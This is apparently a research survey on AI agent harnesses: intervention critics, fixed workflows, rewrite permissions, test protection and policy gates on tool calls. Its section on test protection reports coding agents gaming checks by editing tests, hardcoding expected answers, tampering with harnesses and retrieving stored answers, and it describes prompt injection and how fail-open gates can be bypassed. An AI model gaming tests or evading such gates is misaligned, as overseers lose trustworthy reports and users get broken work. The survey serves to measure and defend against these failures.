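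On a set of research questions, undoing the agent's actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to about 38%, while GLM-4.7's barely changed. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, which often made the agent abandon an answer that was already right. Qwen3-8B did best with no interventions (57%), and following the critic was only slightly better than intervening equally often at random moments (51% against 49%).

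The break-even rule has the same form as the one for repair rounds. If r is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins, intervening helps only when the failure rate is above d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, so the rule predicted a small gain, and the gain in the full test was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before turning on any critic.

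A better risk score doesn't solve the problem, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, explain. Two runs may have the same 82% risk of failure, but a stronger model could still rescue one of them, while the other is already lost. The value of stepping in is

τ = Q(intervene) − Q(continue)

where Q is the expected value of the outcome after costs. A risk score describes only what happens if the agent continues. Calibration makes the score match actual failure rates, but it normally leaves the runs in the same order, so a freely chosen cut-off can only pick out the same groups of runs as before. In one test, calibration cut the error in a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 and didn't improve the decisions at all. Among runs with a predicted risk above 0.7, the best choice was to hand over to an expert in 46% of cases and to give up in 48%.

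Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore replayed runs to the same point, tried continuing, handing over and quitting from there, and used the results to train a controller. On 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 available to take over, the controller handed over 35% of the time and 45% of tasks succeeded. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of the time, and 37% of tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

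The original agents had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gains on arithmetic and research questions were slight. On a scale where success counts as 1 and failure as −1, the controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start would have.

Li and colleagues used replays to test four kinds of help at every step of 1,864 runs. On tasks involving everyday apps, help at a random step lowered the scores of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The signals that best identified failing runs were poor at showing where help would work. In runs that could be rescued, the first error tended to come in the last third, while help worked best in the middle. A monitor trained on these results, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb, raised scores by an average of 7.8 points. This training requires an environment that the developer can rewind, which isn't possible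 with most live systems.

Refusing a write is a simpler case, because the refusal can be useful even if the agent never recovers. If a gate stops the airline's agent from cancelling a ticket against policy, the customer still has the ticket. The gate only has to recognise a forbidden call, not predict whether the whole run will fail.

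## How much of a running program should the agent be allowed to rewrite?

Some agents choose their tool calls one at a time. Others write a short program that makes many calls, and the harness runs it without returning to the model after each one. For example, an airline's agent can write one loop to rebook 50 passengers after a storm. But the program may prove unsuitable halfway through, when some passengers already have new flights, so the developer has to decide how much of the remaining program the agent may change.

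The strictest design doesn't let the agent change any of the program. The developer writes it, and the model only handles specific steps, such as working out what a passenger's message asks for. A looser design lets the model write the plan but locks it before the agent reads any outside data. Some harnesses let the agent correct the arguments of the next call, such as a wrong reservation number, but not change the sequence of calls. The most permissive harnesses let the agent discard the unfinished program and write another.

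### Workflows that the model can't change

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed workflow that Alibaba uses when a Java server runs out of memory. The program finds the server, takes a memory dump, searches the logs and looks up similar past cases. It calls a model at only two points, to explain the cause and to suggest a remedy. A dump briefly freezes the server, so the program does not take one while the server is still handling customer traffic. Before this check was added, about six dumps per quarter hit live servers, and afterwards none did. These figures come from the company's operational records, not a controlled experiment.

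In the main benchmark, systems must produce travel plans that satisfy both the customer's requests and common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The workflow's reported pass rate was 35.6%, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a team of specialised agents, and 10.4% for a ReAct loop. The workflow did slightly worse than ATLAS on the customer's explicit requests, which its code mostly didn't check.

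The size of this gain is doubtful. Qiu and colleagues say they used 1,000 test tasks, but the workflow's three whole-plan pass rates each match a whole number of plans out of 180, the size of a separate validation set. They also count only 11 broken common-sense rules, although by their own figures about 46% of the plans broke at least one. When they gave the other agents the same rules as text, the workflow still led ATLAS by 37.2 to 24.5. They describe this score as the average share of rules satisfied, but by that measure their main results would put both systems above 60.

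*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares hand-built fixed workflows for 19 kinds of task with a ReAct loop that had the same tools and model. The workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate. On questions about financial reports, the workflow got 75% right at $0.12 per 100 questions, while the loop got 32% right at $0.95. The loop did better on date puzzles, with 93% against 84%, but cost over three times as much. Extra steps can also lower accuracy when the model doesn't need them. On questions about a small table of penguins, a single model call with no tools scored 93%, compared with 72% for the loop and 63% for the workflow.

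Weak models may gain more from having ordinary code control the order of their steps. Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, tested this setup on three coding tasks with 13 models of up to 15 billion parameters. The code advanced to the next step only when the model's output passed a check. Success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, at 1.2 to 2.1 times the cost.

### When the task departs from the workflow

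A fixed workflow can handle only the situations its author foresaw. On household tasks, which follow a few set patterns, Qiu and colleagues' workflow solved 97% and a ReAct loop solved 91%. Of 30 simulated science experiments, the workflow solved 17 and the loop 13. Both failed on tasks such as growing plants and working out inheritance, where the agent has to discover something before it can know the next step.

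Qiu and colleagues, who defend fixed workflows, concede that general-purpose agents suit open-ended or fast-changing problems better. But they argue that a workflow fails in a useful way, because it stops at a named step. Their program for sorting Android app crashes has no procedure for one type of crash, and it reports this instead of letting a model guess. However, a workflow stops only where its author wrote a check. When the experimenters removed one check from the Java program, it produced a made-up explanation from an empty set of findings.

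They also argue that workflows take little effort to write. Three of theirs took 87 to 332 lines of code, and over 90% of 53 workflows passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue between a person and a model. Passing meant the workflow completed one trial task and a reviewer approved it, so the figure doesn't show how well the workflows handle unusual cases.

Another reply is to leave the model some freedom inside the structure. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the program control the order of the steps but doesn't restrict how the model reasons within each one. Kumar and colleagues let automatically generated workflows decline a case, which then goes to an ordinary model call. *FlowAgent* (2025) uses a notation meant to keep agents to a workflow while letting them answer requests outside it. It reports good results, but only with simulated users.

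### Fixing the plan before reading outside data

If the model writes a new plan for each request, the developer doesn't have to foresee every task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends fixing this plan before the agent reads any web page, email or document. The main reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. Suppose the plan is to find a company report, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. Hidden text in the report can't add a fourth step that sends the files elsewhere. The hidden text can still end up in the email, because the plan fixes the sequence of actions but not the data passed between them. CaMeL, a 2025 security design, also separates the sequence of actions from untrusted data.

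The drawback is that the agent will carry out a bad plan unless it can replan. But a planner that reads earlier results before replanning may also read the attacker's text, which weakens the protection.

An agent can often commit to a plan in advance without losing accuracy. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned one call at a time with agents that planned every call in advance and replanned only when a call failed. Across four models and five sets of lookup questions, accuracy was about equal in most cases, and planning in advance typically used a third to a half as many tokens. Among the exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% on one set when it planned in advance and 69.1% when it planned step by step, partly because it kept repeating failed calls. On another set, Qwen3 scored 61.5% when it planned step by step and 51.7%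 when it planned in advance.

These agents only looked things up, so a bad plan did no lasting damage. An agent that replans only after a call fails will also miss calls that succeed but return the wrong result, as in Afoud and Wu's question about Sebastian Cabot.

### Three levels of permission

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, measured what an agent gains from wider permission to rewrite. A model first writes a program for a task. As the program runs, the harness repeatedly pauses it before a tool call and asks a reviewer, another call to the same model, whether to change anything. Three permissions determine what the reviewer may do:

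KEEP = {continue}

ARG = KEEP ∪ {edits to the arguments of the next call}

FULL = ARG ∪ {replacements of the unfinished program}

The sign ∪ means the two sets are combined, so each permission includes everything in the one before. Under ARG, the agent could correct a reservation number but not turn a cancellation into a refund. Under all three permissions, the agent may still write a new program after the current one ends.

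The branches start from the same state, as in Zhang, Wan and colleagues' replays. The harness repeats the recorded calls in a fresh copy of the workspace, checks that the results and files match, and then continues each branch under its own permission.

One task was to select students from a set of 150, using basic information and teachers' recommendations. There seem to be two files per student, since one successful run read 300 files in a single call. The original program read the files one at a time and had a budget of 100 calls, so it could never finish.

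Under KEEP, the loop ran until it used up the budget. Under ARG, the reviewer could change which file the program read next, but each read still took one call. Under FULL, the reviewer could replace the loop with a tool that reads many files at once. In one run, it did this after 88 calls, and the task was complete after 94. With a different original program, it made the change after 26 calls and finished after 28.

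A small edit can sometimes achieve the same result. In a version with 75 students, one program already used the tool for reading many files, but passed it only two files at a time. The ARG reviewer extended the list to 75 files, and the run finished in 11 calls. The FULL reviewer could have made the same edit from the same state, but it let the program continue, and the run took 25 calls.

### Why more options can give worse results

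The table shows how many tasks the agents completed under each permission. A "fast" reviewer answers without extended reasoning.

| Tasks | Reviewer | KEEP | ARG | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, three comparisons | Reasoning | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, four comparisons | Fast | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks | Fast | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 87 household tasks | Reasoning | 85 | 86 | 87 |
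| 134 household tasks | Fast | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in everyday apps | Fast | 414 | 413 | 416 |

On the file tasks, full rewriting helped with a reasoning reviewer and never helped overall with a fast one, but the sample is small. For two of the three comparisons with a reasoning reviewer, the 95% intervals for the gain over KEEP were 0 to 39 and −10 to 28 percentage points. The app tasks show almost no difference, even though each rewrite under FULL came with a new allowance of 250 requests.

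Because FULL includes every option in KEEP, a reviewer that always chose correctly could never do worse with FULL. The losses come from reviewers' bad choices. In one task on scoring grades, the original program would have finished in 11 calls. A reviewer replaced it with code that misread commas in the students' addresses, and the run used up all 100 calls without producing the files.

On the 134 household tasks, KEEP solved everything, so rewriting could only do harm, as Wu and colleagues' model of repair rounds would predict.

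Rewriting can also fix failures that the agent would have recovered from anyway. On the 87 household tasks with a reasoning reviewer, the first programs solved 79 tasks under KEEP and 85 under FULL. The recovery procedure, which every agent had, then raised the totals to 85 and 87. FULL therefore solved two more tasks than KEEP but used 29.7 times as many output tokens, about 1.26 million against 42,000.

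### Good repairs that never got to finish

Repeated reviews can also replace a good repair before the repair has finished running. In one task, which required sorting files into folders by date, the program failed because a parent folder was missing, so rewriting it was justified. But the reviewer kept rewriting the program, and two runs of the task failed after 71 and 62 replacements.

Ning and colleagues then replayed each of those replacements from the point where the reviewer had made it, without further interruptions. In the first run, 49 of the 71 replacements would have completed the task, and in the second, 46 of the 62. The reviewer had therefore abandoned working repairs dozens of times. Many of the replacements were probably similar, and all came from one task, so these shares are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

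Two simple ways of protecting a repair once the reviewer has chosen it brought no overall gain. In the first test, the harness kept the first replacement and blocked all later ones. Across 23 runs, this fixed none of the failed runs and made three successful ones fail, because some first repairs were incomplete and needed another revision.

In the second test, the harness protected each replacement for five tool calls. This reduced output tokens by 19.4%, but the agent solved 13 of 20 tasks instead of 14. In the task it lost, the unprotected reviewer had switched to reading 300 files at once after 87 calls, just in time to finish. A rule that only counts calls protects failing repairs as well as working ones. A better rule might allow a new revision only after an error or a lack of progress, but Ning and colleagues didn't test one.

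### Repairing one step or planning again

A harness can try a small edit before a full rewrite. *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a graph that records what each step needs and produces. When a step fails, the harness may change its arguments, add a missing earlier step, substitute another action, reconnect nearby steps, or skip the step if its result already exists. If none of these repairs works, it makes a new plan, and if that fails too, it hands the task to a ReAct loop.

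On household tasks, the system scored 80.6% with local repair, 78.6% with no repair and 77.4% when it replanned after every failure. The order was the same on simulated science tasks. Xia and colleagues say replanning did worst because it discards completed steps and then repeats them. That is plausible, but replanning scored only about one point below no repair, which is roughly the variation between runs. The difference between local repair and replanning is clearer, at about three points.

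*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a new plan unnecessarily changes a disrupted trip. The researchers made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable in accepted itineraries. They tested 500 cases with one disruption, 125 of which had no solution and called for a refusal, and 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions.

In the first method, a model extracted the customer's requirements, then a constraint solver built a new itinerary. The second used IPyHOPPER, a conventional planning program that repairs the affected part of a plan and widens the repair if necessary. In the third, a model edited the itinerary directly. The table gives ranges where the experimenters tried three different models.

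| Method | Success, one disruption | Original plan kept | Success, several disruptions | Original plan kept | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan from solver | 85–97% | 65% | 84–93% | 57% | 938–1,594 |
| IPyHOPPER repair | 97% | 93% | 89% | 87% | 0 |
| Edits by a model | 67–89% | 92–93% | 67–76% | 86–87% | 19,486–67,631 |

With one disruption, IPyHOPPER matched the best solver result and changed one item on average, while the solver changed six to seven. With several disruptions, the best solver version fixed slightly more trips but changed about nine items, compared with about two for IPyHOPPER. IPyHOPPER hit its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases. The model's edits were as small as IPyHOPPER's, but it failed more often and used by far the most tokens.

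Nobody told the solver to preserve the old itinerary, so the experiment doesn't show that replanning always disrupts a trip this much. IPyHOPPER also needed a structured description of how trips fit together, which a developer has to write. But if the customer has already booked, every unnecessary change could mean cancelling one hotel and paying for another.

### Rewriting without repeating finished work

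Even a good rewrite can do harm if it repeats calls that have already changed something. If the airline's agent rewrites its loop after rebooking 20 passengers, the new loop must not book those 20 again. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) therefore lets the model rewrite the code around a completed call but not the call itself.

The harness identifies each completed call by its place in the program, its branch if several calls run in parallel, and how many times that line has run. Before a rewritten program starts, a gate rejects it if it removes or alters the code of a completed call. When the program reaches a completed call, the harness returns the saved result. If the call's arguments have changed, the run stops, which avoids both paying for the call again and returning an outdated result. In a test with six parallel image requests, the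 job took seven paid calls, while a full rerun would have brought the total to twelve.

The gate also blocks some harmless rewrites. In one case, the model moved an image request into a separate function without changing what it did. This changed the request's place in the program, so the harness would have treated it as new work and paid for it again. The gate rejected the rewrite before it could spend anything. Jiang, Pan and Wu prove that no identity based only on such local information can recognise every moved call without sometimes reusing the wrong result. They chose to accept the extra rejections, which require another rewrite, rather than risk paying twice for the same call.

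## How are tests and checking code protected from the agent's own edits?

A correction loop for code usually ends when the tests pass, so an agent that can edit the tests can end the loop without fixing the code. It can also leave the tests alone and write a program that gives the expected results for the tested inputs but wrong results for others. File protections prevent only the first shortcut, so their value depends on which one agents take.

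### How often agents take a shortcut

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that no program that followed the task could pass. They told the models not to edit the tests and counted every pass as cheating. With one wrong expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of the short programming problems. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on project tasks with contradictory tests, they edited the tests in over 79% of cases. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of shortcuts.

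These rates describe agents that cannot succeed honestly, not agents doing ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested both situations, with three commercial coding agents from 2025 that had free access to the test files. The agents rarely took shortcuts on 145 sound problems. On nine problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers, they wrote expected answers into their programs in a third of the runs.

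Three studies tested newer models. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) ran eight models on the same nine faulty problems. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave seven models 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on short problems from *ImpossibleBench*. The percentages below come from the published counts. They exclude runs with added warnings or reporting tools, except for the half of Ozer and Nti's runs that mentioned a human auditor.

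| Study | Runs | Changed the test files | Fitted the program to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, sound problems | 435 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Gabor and colleagues, faulty tests | 27 | 0% | 33% |
| Gomez, faulty tests | 360 | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| Ozer and Nti, contradictory tests | 840 | 3.2% | 52.4% |
| Ghosh, impossible tests | 480 | 0% | 9.6% |

In every row with faulty tests, fitting the program to the tests was the more common shortcut. Gomez's rates are high partly because the experiment left out six models that rarely cheated in a first screening. The rates also vary widely with the tasks and the wording of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 of Ozer and Nti's runs, but it fitted its program to the wrong test in 39 of the 90 tasks where Ghosh used a single wrong value.

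Limiting an agent to a few retries prevents little of this cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback instead of one, the average cheating rate on the contradictory project tasks rose only from 33% to 38%. In Ghosh's runs, the model typically cheated on its fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run any test.

### Locking, hiding and restoring the tests

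The simplest protection is to make the test files read-only. The agent can still run the tests and read the failures, but the operating system blocks its edits. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, models solved tasks honestly about as often as they did when they could edit the tests. Cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had cheated mainly by editing tests. Models could still cheat by tailoring their programs to the tests.

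Hiding the tests removes both shortcuts because the agent doesn't know which tests its code must pass. In the same experiment, hiding them cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, presumably because they had lost useful information about what the program should do.

One compromise is to show the agent most of the tests and hide the rest. Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. On the sound problems, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were honest attempts that failed only one. Three other programs used rough approximations that passed every test, so the hidden tests also missed some shortcuts.

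The harness can also overwrite the test files with the originals before it scores the work. Zhong and colleagues did this in their read-only condition, so their result doesn't separate the effect of restoring the files from that of read-only access. Restoring the files only at the end protects the score, but an agent that has altered a test will still see it pass and stop correcting its work. To protect self-correction too, the harness has to restore the files before every check.

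*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports tampering rates in training runs after the team had closed some known leaks. The agent tampered with tests in 3.7% of runs, which passed 47% of the time, and with the checking harness in 8.3%, which passed 41% of the time. The overall pass rate was 60%. This suggests that tampering no longer helped the agent pass, although the lower rates may also reflect agents tampering more on tasks they find hard. Runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, and locking the test files would not have prevented the retrieval.

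The team then penalised suspicious steps during training. On average across three benchmarks, passes with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team used the same monitor to apply the penalty and to measure the results, so a pass that relied on a shortcut the monitor couldn't detect would be counted as a pass without one.

### Running the checks out of reach

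A locked file offers little protection if the agent can interfere with the program that runs the tests. Ghosh therefore confined each agent to a container, an isolated environment with its own files and no network access. After the container stopped, the harness copied out the finished work and ran the checks on the copy in fresh containers. A separate program outside the agent's container recorded and signed every tool call.

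The signed record protects the evidence that a reviewer reads. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the agent's own transcript hid two calls from a simple keyword-based reviewer, but the signed record still contained them. Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs, so this protection has yet to stop a real attempt. Isolation can't prevent an agent from writing a program to fit the visible tests. Coded rules applied to the protected record caught 27 of 55 such cheats, and a model judge caught all 55.

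### Letting ordinary code apply the changes

A stricter harness gives the agent no write access. Instead, the agent submits a patch, a structured list of proposed changes that names each file and the text to replace. Ordinary code checks the patch's size and whether every file it names is on the developer's list of editable files, which leaves out the tests and scoring code. It applies the patch only if both checks pass. None of these experiments measured the effect of the list of editable files by itself.

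*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* builds a whole system around this idea. Its designer, Vansh Wahi, ran loops that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of other agents, mostly ones that review contracts, to raise their scores on sets of test cases. The system, called PROCTOR, divides the work among four roles:

- The orchestrator runs the evaluations and is the only role with tools or write access.
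- The critic reads the failed training cases and explains the cause, but may not write new instructions.
- The optimizer turns that explanation into a patch, which it can neither apply nor test.
- The teacher, a model judge, reviews the text of the patch.

The last three roles have no tools and receive only what the orchestrator sends them. Before the teacher sees a patch, code checks that it adds at most one example and makes at most two edits, or five if the critic has called for a restructuring. Code also rejects text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and any patch that breaks the required output format. If M is the result of these coded checks, T the teacher's verdict and R the measured pass rate on the training cases, the full rule is

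apply patch p if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep it if R(instructions with p) ≥ R(instructions without p)

A rejected patch goes back to the optimizer, which gets three attempts before the orchestrator restores the last good version.

The orchestrator splits the cases into training and held-out groups once and never changes the split. The other roles never see the held-out cases, and the orchestrator sees only the overall score on them. On the largest set, scores rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the new instructions weren't merely tailored to the training cases. Seven of the ten sets had fewer than 20 cases, too few for any to be held out.

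Wahi also plants a case that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score means the answers have leaked. The idea came from an accident in which agents with file access found stored answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one whose expected answer made no sense. Without file access or stored answers, the same agent scored 68.1%.

### What PROCTOR's checks caught

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counts 13 changes that the automatic checks rejected or reversed. Six had passed the coded checks and the teacher's review but then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are the best evidence of what the teacher missed, since it could read the text of a patch but couldn't tell how the agent would behave with it. However, the contract scores also depended partly on model judges, so the measurement that exposed these mistakes didn't rely on code alone.

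The other seven are weaker evidence because the coded checks run before the teacher gives an opinion. Three patches contained instructions for the agent to use files or commands. Two were rejected for adding too many examples, because the optimizer's instructions allowed three while the check allowed one. Another rejection came from the planted case.

The last of the 13 was a patch that replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the scoring code filled in a rating of 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was closer to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken version. Wahi lists this among the changes the automatic checks stopped, but elsewhere says only a human audit caught it.

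In one run, the extra roles used about 15,000 tokens, compared with roughly 45 million for the evaluations. Wahi doesn't compare PROCTOR with a single agent that holds all the powers, so its effect on honest progress is unknown. The orchestrator is also an agent, so the design concentrates write access in one place but doesn't take it away from models entirely.

### When an agent's harness is what changes

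Some systems let a model rewrite the harness. In *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reads records of a smaller model's coding runs and proposes changes to the smaller model's prompts, tool handling or main loop. Training also updates the smaller model as the harness changes. Opus may not change the training framework or the format of the smaller model's actions, and the program that decides whether a task counts as solved stays fixed.

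A new version must first pass a structural check. For command-line tasks, it must also complete a trial run and then a validation on 20 tasks. Between training steps, accepted versions join a pool, where further trials determine how often the system uses them. A separate gate checks for code that would reveal the hidden tests to the model.

In one search, this gate rejected all six proposals for trying to restore access to the tests, so the search produced no usable harness. In the main run, the researchers inspected five accepted versions and found none that restored access. These samples are too small to show how often the gate misses a leak or rejects a harmless change.

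The full system solved 27.6% of 110 software tasks, compared with 20.3% when only the model was trained and 21.2% when only the harness changed. The checks on new harnesses increased compute use by about 10%. The protection had one gap during training, because the harness supplied the score used to choose which groups of runs to learn from. In the original harness, that score was the share of tests passed, but in some rewritten harnesses it also included credit for how the agent worked. The final results didn't depend on this score.

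### When the protected test is wrong

The main drawback of these protections is that the agent can't correct a bad test. In Gomez's experiment, agents changed test files in 95 runs across four conditions, and in 70 of those runs they also submitted a correct program. Many of these edits may have been meant to fix a test that rejected good work. Making the test files read-only would have prevented any such fixes as well as cheating.

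Wrong answers in protected scoring data can also do damage in an improvement loop. One of Wahi's data imports marked some contract clauses as acceptable even though human reviewers had called them violations, and freezing the data would have preserved that mistake. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the scoring counted those reports as errors, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions.

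Agents therefore need a way to report a bad test without editing it. In a short added instruction, Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification takes priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that they may report the conflict. With this instruction, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person. This cut cheating on the contradictory project tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but slightly lowered honest success. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

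Gomez tested a reporting tool and a written policy against cheating, separately and together. The tool alone lowered the cheating rate from 23.6% to 15.0%, the policy alone to 9.7%, and both together to 5.3%, with no detectable change in solved tasks or cost. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault. The experiment covered only nine problems, and the prompt included advice that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, which may account for some of the tool's effect. With both measures in place, two Gemini models accounted for all 19 runs that still involved cheating. In 15 of those runs, the agent changed the test files, which a read-only lock is designed to prevent.

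## How does a hand-written gate stop a forbidden write, and how well does it work?

A developer can make a test file read-only because the agent never needs to change it, but an airline's agent needs to cancel tickets, so the harness has to judge each cancellation separately. Reddy and colleagues hand-wrote gates to make these judgments and tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

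### From a proposed call to a verdict

The harness holds each proposed call and passes it to the gates in a fixed order. The first rejection ends the check, and the model receives that gate's reason instead of the tool's result. The gates read only data that the agent could also look up, so they have no access to the benchmark's answers.

The main experiment used four gates. One decides whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation. The others block changes to the number of passengers, baggage updates that break the pricing rules, and writes to records that the agent hasn't yet read. In pseudocode, the cancellation gate looks roughly like this, with the policy's four grounds for cancelling as Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, list them:

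```
cancellation_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool is not "cancel_reservation":        return ALLOW
    r = db.reservations[args.reservation_id]
    if the customer has flown any part of r:    return REJECT("trip partly flown")
    if r is less than 24 hours old:             return ALLOW
    if the airline cancelled a flight in r:     return ALLOW
    if r.cabin is "business":                   return ALLOW
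    if r includes insurance:                    return ALLOW
    return REJECT("no ground for cancelling applies")
```

None of the four grounds applies to the customer with a six-day-old basic economy ticket, so the last line rejects the call no matter what she writes. In one benchmark task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates solved it in 16 of 16 runs across several models and settings, while agents without gates solved it at most once in 16 runs.

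Even a rule this short requires interpreting the policy. Reddy and colleagues' gate accounts for flown segments. Zhang, Kweon and Han dropped that condition from their rules because some of the benchmark's reference solutions cancelled partly flown trips.

### Why the tool doesn't catch the mistake

The airline's written policy warns twice that the booking system doesn't enforce the cancellation rules, so the model has to apply them every time. When the model misses one, the tool cancels the ticket anyway and leaves the booking in the wrong state without reporting an error.

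A self-enforcing tool checks the rule itself. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the cancellation function checks that the order is still pending and the reason is valid. If either check fails, the function returns an error and changes nothing, and the agent can then try something else.

When a tool already enforces a rule, a gate in front of it repeats the check and adds another place for bugs. Reddy and colleagues tried this on eight retail tasks, and successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The difference is within the margin of error, but much of it came from a bug that blocked corrected retries the tool would have accepted. They advise developers in this position to skip the gate or put the rule inside the tool.

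The other negative control used BFCL, a function-calling benchmark in which bad calls generally return errors. The gate checked calls against the functions' definitions and never fired in 200 conversations, so the difference in success rate (52.5% without the gate, 51.0% with it) mainly shows how much scores vary between identical set-ups.

### When the gate itself breaks

Suppose a reservation has no booking time, so the gate crashes when calculating the ticket's age. Reddy and colleagues' harness is fail-open, so it records the error and lets the cancellation run. A fail-closed harness would block the cancellation. Anyone who finds an input that crashes a fail-open gate can get past it.

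Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a fail-closed design. They drafted the rules with a model's help, corrected them by hand, and wrote them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. A call runs only under this condition:

allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ended in an error)

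An action without a permit is therefore forbidden by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The condition about errors matters because missing data doesn't always crash a program. If a flight's status is blank, a test for "flown" may return false, and the pseudocode above would continue as if the customer hadn't travelled yet. LeanGuard treats the blank as an error and blocks the call.

A fail-closed harness also blocks calls when its own code fails. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, the harness stopped 1,702 calls. It stopped 72 of them, about 4%, because of a fault in the code that gathers facts for the rules, and a fail-open harness would have let those calls through. Refusing is safer when the call is a payment that nobody can reverse, but letting the write through probably does less harm when it is a note in a customer's file.

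### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, five times on each of 50 tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the customers. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates and 105 of 250 (42.0%) with the four gates, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval, 4.0 to 21.2).

They then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain as before. The interval for the gain, 4.1 to 21.3 percentage points, was no narrower despite three times as many runs, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. The repeat rules out lucky sampling as the cause of the gain, but it gives little evidence about how well the gates would work on other tasks.

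The agent also became more consistent. It solved 13 tasks in all five runs, up from 4, which raised pass^5 from 8.0% to 26.0%.

If the gates caused the gain, it should appear on the tasks where they rejected something. They rejected 132 calls, spread over 83 of the 250 runs. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighting each group by its share of the tasks gives back the overall gain:

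(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

A gate that never rejects a call can't change a run, so the gates account for about 10 points. The other 2.4 are consistent with chance. How the tasks were sorted may also contribute, because a task entered the second group only if the agent happened to propose no blocked write in any of its gated runs.

Even with gates, two-thirds of the runs on the first group of tasks failed, including those in which the agent repeatedly got the same refusal.

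The gain also depends on how often customers ask for forbidden things. Success rose by 30.0 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues had selected for having many such requests.

### Results with other models

With GPT-5.2, the same four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test. The gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, so this stronger model still attempted forbidden writes.

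*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) is a partial replication that uses different rules and a different simulated customer. Its monitor, FORGE, uses a policy written in the logic language Datalog. Zhang, Kweon and Han ran a third test on the airline tasks, using rules that a model had compiled from the policy.

| Study | Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
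|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | GPT-5.2 | 200 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 82.5% | 81.0% |
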